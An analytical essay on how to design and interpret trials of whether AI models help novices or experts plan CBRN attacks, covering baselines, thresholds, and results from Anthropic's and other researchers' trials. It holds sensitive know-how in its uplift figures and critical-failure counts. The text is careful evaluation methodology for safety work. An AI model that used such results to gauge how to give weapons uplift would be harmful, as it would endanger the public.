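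*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends tracking what participants use, through activity logs, browser extensions or screen recordings. Dropping everyone who broke the rules could bias the comparison, because people who look for forbidden help may be more determined, or more stuck, than the rest. The guidelines therefore recommend analyzing all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, and treating estimates that adjust for rule-breaking as a secondary check. In the example, dividing the measured gain of 15 points by the 75% who followed the rules recovers the true gain of 20 points. This works only if the rule-breakers benefited as much as people who had the model openly, and if the researchers know how many rule-breakers there were.

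Search engines make the problem harder because participants can see AI-written summaries without breaking any rule. Zhang and colleagues hid the summaries, which removes the most visible source of AI text, but no browser setting can remove every web page written with AI. Hiding the summaries from the control group also means that the study no longer measures what the model adds to the internet as people now use it. It instead gives a better estimate of what AI adds altogether, which is closer to OpenAI's policy of comparing its models with the tools of 2021.

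A study with enough participants could randomly divide its control group between search with AI summaries and search without them. The difference in their scores would show how much the summaries help. Experts need the same search conditions as the novices in the control group. An expert baseline from before search engines showed AI summaries is not comparable with a newer one, even if both groups were told they could use anything except a chatbot.

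### Would a detailed description serve better?

Romero-Severson and colleagues reject most of this approach. After their pilot at Los Alamos, they concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They also say regulators and designers don't currently need a single "go/no-go" answer from such studies, and would learn more from a detailed account of how a model changes people's behaviour.

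The researchers recommend dividing a procedure into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one, and recording the number and type of mistakes in each. Observers should note what participants do with the model and the equipment, and avoid guessing what they think. Developers can use these records to identify safeguards that they could not identify from a success rate. For example, confusion over laboratory equipment led the researchers to propose that models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating it.

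Variation between people is a weaker objection to running a trial. It means the trial needs more participants and costs more, but random assignment is designed to deal with it, and a description of five people per group has the same problem. If the most able volunteers happen to get the model, observers may credit the model with what those volunteers would have done anyway.

The alternative rule for the size of a study is also too lenient. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that the number of people in the group with the model should be about one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people, which they say would allow a study to detect help that works about 1% of the time. But if each person has a 1% chance of success, a group of 100 has a 37% chance of producing no successes, and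 it takes about 300 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. The rule also treats an attacker's persistence and a participant's success rate as the same quantity, which they are not.

Their point about decisions is stronger, but it depends on the study's purpose. When researchers don't yet know where novices get stuck or whether a task is suitable, money is better spent on carefully observing a few people. A non-inferiority test on a badly chosen task would give a precise result that doesn't address what the researchers need to know. Observation is also more useful when a developer wants to change a model's behaviour, because the developer needs to know which advice helped and which misled.

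A hypothesis test becomes necessary when a policy attaches consequences to crossing a threshold. The developer must then decide whether novices have reached expert level, and a detailed description of ten people can't settle that yes-or-no question. Unless the developer fixes a margin and an error rate in advance, it could find support for either decision in the same notes.

The two methods can share the same participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends collecting chat logs, screen recordings and interviews alongside the scores, and listing likely causes of failure beforehand. Active Site's trial kept such records, and Rodriguez and colleagues later used them to discover that many participants had failed because of bad plans. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose one or more large studies, possibly run by a consortium, to find out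 where models help people. Researchers would then design cheap tests of those points for each new model, since they could not repeat the full study every time.

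## Is an expert without a model the right standard?

Even a well-run study can be no more useful than the standard it tests. Novices with a model may add to the danger long before they match experts without one, and matching experts means little on a task where the experts usually fail. The standard may also draw attention away from what experts can do with a model, and it becomes harder to apply as fewer experts work without one.

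### Small gains for many novices

The expected number of successful attacks depends on how many people try and how often they succeed. If A novices attempt an attack, a model adds about A × (NM − N) successes, regardless of the expert score, E.

Suppose 1,000 novices would attempt an attack, 0.1% would succeed without a model, and experts succeed 20% of the time. One model is easy to use and helps every novice a little. Another is so hard to use that it helps only 20 novices, but it brings those 20 to expert level.

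| | Easy model | Hard model |
|---|---|---|
| Novices it helps | 1,000 | 20 |
| Their success rate with the model | 1% | 20% |
| Extra successes | 9 | 4 |
| Do they match experts? | No | Yes |

When each model is tested with the people it helps, only the hard model meets a parity criterion, although the easy model adds more than twice as many successes. A rule based on gap closure would also miss the easy model, which closes less than 5% of the gap, but a rule based on the ratio of success rates would identify it, since novices succeed ten times as often with the model as without it.

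Gupta and colleagues' rule for material uplift would also miss the easy model, because it requires a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scale, or 10 percentage points when the measure is a probability of success.

This objection depends on A, which no trial can measure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people. David Manheim, who founded a research organisation concerned with long-term risks, points out in the same article that most people don't want to commit terrorism. If only ten novices would try, the easy model adds 0.09 expected successes instead of nine.

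The population argument also needs a lower limit. Without one, it would justify restricting search engines and textbooks, which help many people slightly, and few would support that. Small effects are also expensive to detect. A trial would need more than 1,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% success rate from 0.1%. At Active Site's cost per person for its laboratory trial, that would be roughly $26 million. The argument is therefore a good reason to act well before novices reach parity with experts, but it doesn't give a threshold that a trial of ordinary size could test.

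### When the experts usually fail

Matching an expert can also be too low a threshold. Suppose a project has five stages and an expert without a model gets through each one 40% of the time. The expert completes the whole project about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), so a novice who matches that rate still fails about 99 times in 100.

An absolute standard avoids this problem by measuring how often people with the model complete the whole task. Active Site's main measure, completion of all three core tasks, is an example. But someone still has to decide what success rate counts as dangerous.

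Gupta and colleagues based their levels on historical plots. Of 89 biological plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, 23 led to a release, so the researchers set the level for that outcome at 26%. They then asked specialists to estimate the chance that each plan would succeed. The table shows the lower of two average estimates, one from technical specialists and one from specialists in areas such as terrorism and law enforcement.

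| Domain | Release: bar | Release: plans with the model | Mass casualties: bar | Mass casualties: plans with the model | Material uplift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 55% | 11% | 3% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 26% | 7% | 4% | 2.6% | No |
| Radiological | 7% | 23% | 2% | 21% | Yes |

The chemical plans met the threshold for mass casualties even though the study found no material uplift in that domain. An absolute threshold used alone can therefore count against a model even if people would have done nearly as well without it. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by requiring both material uplift and a high enough absolute level.

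However, their two requirements work poorly together when success rates are low. Technical specialists gave the biological plans an average 7% chance of leading to a release. A 10-point gain on this measure was impossible because the control group's average could not be below zero. The model could still have shown material uplift on other measures, such as a plan's accuracy, but not on the one closest to real success.

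The specialists' estimates also don't seem directly comparable with the historical rates. Specialists gave the chemical plans an 11% chance of releasing a weapon and the same chance of causing mass casualties. In the historical data, only 11 of 214 chemical releases, about 5%, caused 100 or more casualties. If specialists overestimate the damage from a release, comparing their estimates with historical rates makes the plans look more dangerous than they are.

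A low success rate is not necessarily safe either. If 1,000 people attempt the five-stage project and 1% complete it, ten succeed. The acceptable rate depends on the number of attempts and the harm each success would do. Both are unknown, which is also a problem for the population argument.

Experts are still useful under an absolute standard because their success rate shows whether the task is feasible, as it does in a laboratory trial. A developer could combine the two standards by treating parity as a danger sign only when the experts' success rate exceeds some minimum.

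### Trained biologists with a model

A third objection is that comparing novices with unaided experts ignores EM, the score of experts with the model. Anthropic has measured EM by asking biologists with PhD-level training to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus with a model's help. The marking scheme includes 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably ruin the procedure. The table gives the results of several trials for the groups that had a model.

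| Model | Average score | Ratio to control group | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3% | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.8% | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | – | 4.3 |

Before the Opus 4.5 trial in 2025, Anthropic registered that a ratio above 2, or an average below 4.5 critical failures, would be an important sign of growing capability. Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the first threshold. Judging from the reported figures, its control group averaged about 34%, compared with 27% in the Opus 4 trial, probably because participants had four days instead of two. On these figures, the gain from the model rose from about 22 percentage points to 33, while the ratio barely moved. With the earlier control group's average, the ratio would have been 2.4. Anthropic was right to use the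 control group that had the same amount of time, but it set the first threshold on the ratio, which hid most of the improvement.

The Mythos Preview trial in 2026 involved 28 biologists without expertise in biological weapons or defence. Six had only the internet, ten had Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. The model also worked alone in five runs, which some accounts include to give 33 participants. Anthropic reports that the group with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group, but nobody produced a complete one. The model working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it.

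The size of the gain is uncertain because Anthropic gives the average scores only in a chart. One reading of the chart is 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone, a ratio of 1.7. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, gives 0.27 for the internet-only group, which would make the ratio 2.4. The two ratios fall on either side of the twofold threshold that Anthropic had used for Opus 4.5.

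The average of 4.3 critical failures would also have met the 2025 criterion, but by then Anthropic had a stricter one and considered a result notable only if the average was below 1.8. A rough calculation supports the stricter level. If all 18 failures were equally likely and independent, the chance that a protocol had none would be 0.6% at an average of 4.5 and 15% at an average of 1.8. Anthropic had called the old criterion highly conservative and warned that it might change. Still, a result that would have counted as important under the old criterion fell well short of the new one.

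In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Expert graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. The trial had no control group, so the graders had to estimate how much the model had contributed. By contrast, Anthropic says that specialists who tested the model could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. This suggests that people with the most relevant knowledge got furthest with the model, but they might also have got furthest without it.

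More than a dozen specialists rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant the model gave information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biology specialists gave it a 3, which meant its help was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable colleague. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for insights like those of a world-leading expert.

Anthropic reserves CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, for help of roughly that highest kind. It acknowledges that its policy's phrase "significant help", read literally, would already cover Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make experts more productive. An earlier version of the policy described a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists coming close to a world-class state weapons programme. This also compares people with more skilled ones, but one level higher, and researchers can hardly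 recruit a state weapons programme as the baseline.

Anthropic's later judgements were less certain. In June 2026, it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic thought Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who lack the ability to make such weapons, but was unsure how much it might speed up people who already have expertise.

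### Which uplift gives the earlier warning?

The main reason to measure experts first is that trained people may get more from a model, as Hong and colleagues also suggest. If they do, they should benefit from a new capability before novices. Experts may have had the same help for years by the time novices succeed in a trial, so a policy that waits for novice uplift would react late.

Past attacks support some of this concern. People with advanced scientific training worked on the weapons of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Someone with partial training may need help with only one or two steps, while a novice needs help with nearly all of them.

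Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, suggests that a model might first be able to reason about a new threat with someone who already understands it, then with other experts, and finally with unskilled people. Esvelt had helped write an unpublished report on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. He asked 12 people with graduate training in biology to predict the consequences of releasing such bacteria. The ten who had Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 28.5 out of 100, while the two with only web search averaged 43.5. When Esvelt questioned the model himself, trying not to give away the answer, its summary scored 80.2.

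The experiment shows that a model may have an ability that most trained users don't bring out. But it does not show that experts gain first, since Esvelt already knew the answer and the model added nothing to what he could do. He acknowledges that he may also have guided the model unintentionally. Only two people worked without the model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the answers. Esvelt adds that a new model could skip a stage, in which case experts would provide little or no warning.

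The strongest reason to keep measuring novices is their number. Suppose a country has 300 million people without advanced biology training and 200,000 biologists with doctorates, and one person in a million in each group wants to commit mass murder. The expected number of would-be attackers is then 300 among the novices and 0.2 among the experts. A model that raises the novices' chance of success by 0.01 percentage points would add as many expected successful attacks as one that raises the experts' chance by 15 points.

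This ratio of 1,500 to 1 depends heavily on the assumptions. If an attack by an expert did 100 times as much damage as one by a novice, a 15-point gain for experts would matter as much as a 1-point gain for novices. The ratio is also irrelevant if the model doesn't help novices, so the uncertainty in Active Site's results matters a lot. According to Transformer, the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks remain very rare. This suggests that few skilled people want to carry one out.

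Gupta and colleagues go further and exclude experts from their study. They argue that skilled people can already plan such attacks, so including them would confuse existing ability with uplift. A randomised trial among experts avoids this problem because the control group has the same existing ability. Anthropic's results also cast doubt on whether skilled people can already plan such attacks, since biologists with PhD-level training scored only about a third of the marks using just the internet.

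For biological plans, Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone with a biology degree, while Anthropic tested people with doctorates. Graduates with some laboratory experience but no doctorate fit neither group. There are far more of them than specialists, and they are far better prepared than the novices, so both arguments support testing them.

Several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least. One warned that it might only seem this way because people miss a model's errors outside their own field. Only a trial that includes both novices and experts, and has their work marked independently, can show which explanation is right.

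### A baseline that moves

Experts who never use a model are becoming harder to find. A developer can keep using old expert scores, which reflect how experts used to work, or compare novices with experts who use current tools, which means the threshold rises as models improve. The developer faces a similar choice for the control group.

If the baseline is a world without AI, such as OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools or Anthropic's of 2023 tools, the comparison measures the total effect of AI up to now. Using models already available as the baseline measures only what the newest model adds.

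An invented series of ten releases shows how far the two can diverge. Without AI, novices succeed 10% of the time and experts succeed 40% of the time. Each release adds 3 percentage points to the novices' success rate.

| | First release | Fourth release | Tenth release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices' success with the newest model | 13% | 22% | 40% |
| Gain over the previous release | 3 points | 3 points | 3 points |
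| Gain over no AI | 3 points | 12 points | 30 points |
| Ratio to the previous release | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |

If each release adds 3 points to novices' success rate, a developer that acts only when a new model adds 10 points over its predecessor never acts. The fourth release exceeds that threshold when compared with no AI. The ratio between successive releases' success rates also falls, which makes the later models look less worrying than the earlier ones. By the tenth release, novices match experts who work without AI. But if experts also gain 3 points from each release, those who use the model now succeed 70% of the time, and novices are as far behind them as they were at the start.

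Anthropic recognised this danger in its 2025 report on Opus 4.5. The model scored 52.4% on a test of creative biology, which Anthropic called a slight increase over the 48.8% scored by the best earlier Claude models listed. But Opus 4.5 was far ahead of biologists with doctorates, who had scored 14% on a subset of the questions. Anthropic warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold, and did not treat the test as strong evidence that the model was safe.

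Even so, comparisons with earlier models recur. In the trial of catastrophic scenarios, a plan would have counted as notable only if the results were also distinguishable from those of previous models. In May 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In July, it described Claude Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already available.

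This reasoning has some force for a single release, because withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can already use an equally capable one. But it holds only if the new model's safeguards are at least as strong as the older model's, and any mistake in assessing the older model carries over to the new one. Each developer can also point to its competitors' models, so every release may look harmless while the industry raises the risk considerably.

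One practical drawback of comparing a model with a world without AI is that AI text now reaches control groups through search. Another is that the comparison can no longer distinguish one release from another once every new model is far above the baseline. In an earlier explanation of its trials, Anthropic argued that researchers should compare a model's usefulness with the most easily accessible alternative, which at the time was the internet. For many people that alternative is now a free chatbot, so the principle leads to a moving baseline, while the company's stated baseline of 2023 stays fixed. Developers need the fixed baseline to decide whether AI has made safeguards necessary and the moving one to decide how much difference a particular model makes.

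### What each standard would require of a study

| Standard | People to compare | What else researchers need |
|---|---|---|
| Small gains for many novices | Large groups of novices with and without the model | An outside estimate of how many people would attempt an attack |
| Absolute success | People with the model, and a control group to show whether the model was responsible | A whole task with a physical result, and a success rate fixed in advance |
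| Help to experts | Experts with and without the model | Tasks hard enough that experts can improve |
| Total effect of AI | People with the model and people without any AI | Strict control of AI use, or comparable scores from before AI |
| Effect of one release | People with the new model and people with the best available one | Equal training, time and safeguards for both models |

The scarcity of experts matters less if each one works both with and without the model, on two different tasks of similar difficulty. Suppose experts' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the model adds 10. A trial with separate groups needs about 126 experts for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. If each expert does both tasks and the two scores have a correlation of 0.6, about 26 experts are enough. Half should start with the model and half without it, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

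The order matters in Gupta and colleagues' study because one group wrote plans without the model on the first day, then revised them with it for up to four more hours on the second. No group revised its plans without the model, so the extra time could account for some of the improvement. Giving the control group a second day to revise without the model would have separated the effect of the model from that of the extra time.

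Researchers can measure the total effect of AI and the effect of one release in one trial with three groups: one without AI, one with the best model already available, and one with the new model. Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial had this structure, but its group without AI had only six people. Adding up gains from separate trials is a poor substitute because the errors accumulate. If each of ten gains has an independent standard error of 3 points, their sum has a standard error of about 9.5 points. Including the same older model in every trial would provide a fixed reference. An open-weight model suits this purpose because researchers can download a copy that its developer cannot withdraw or change.
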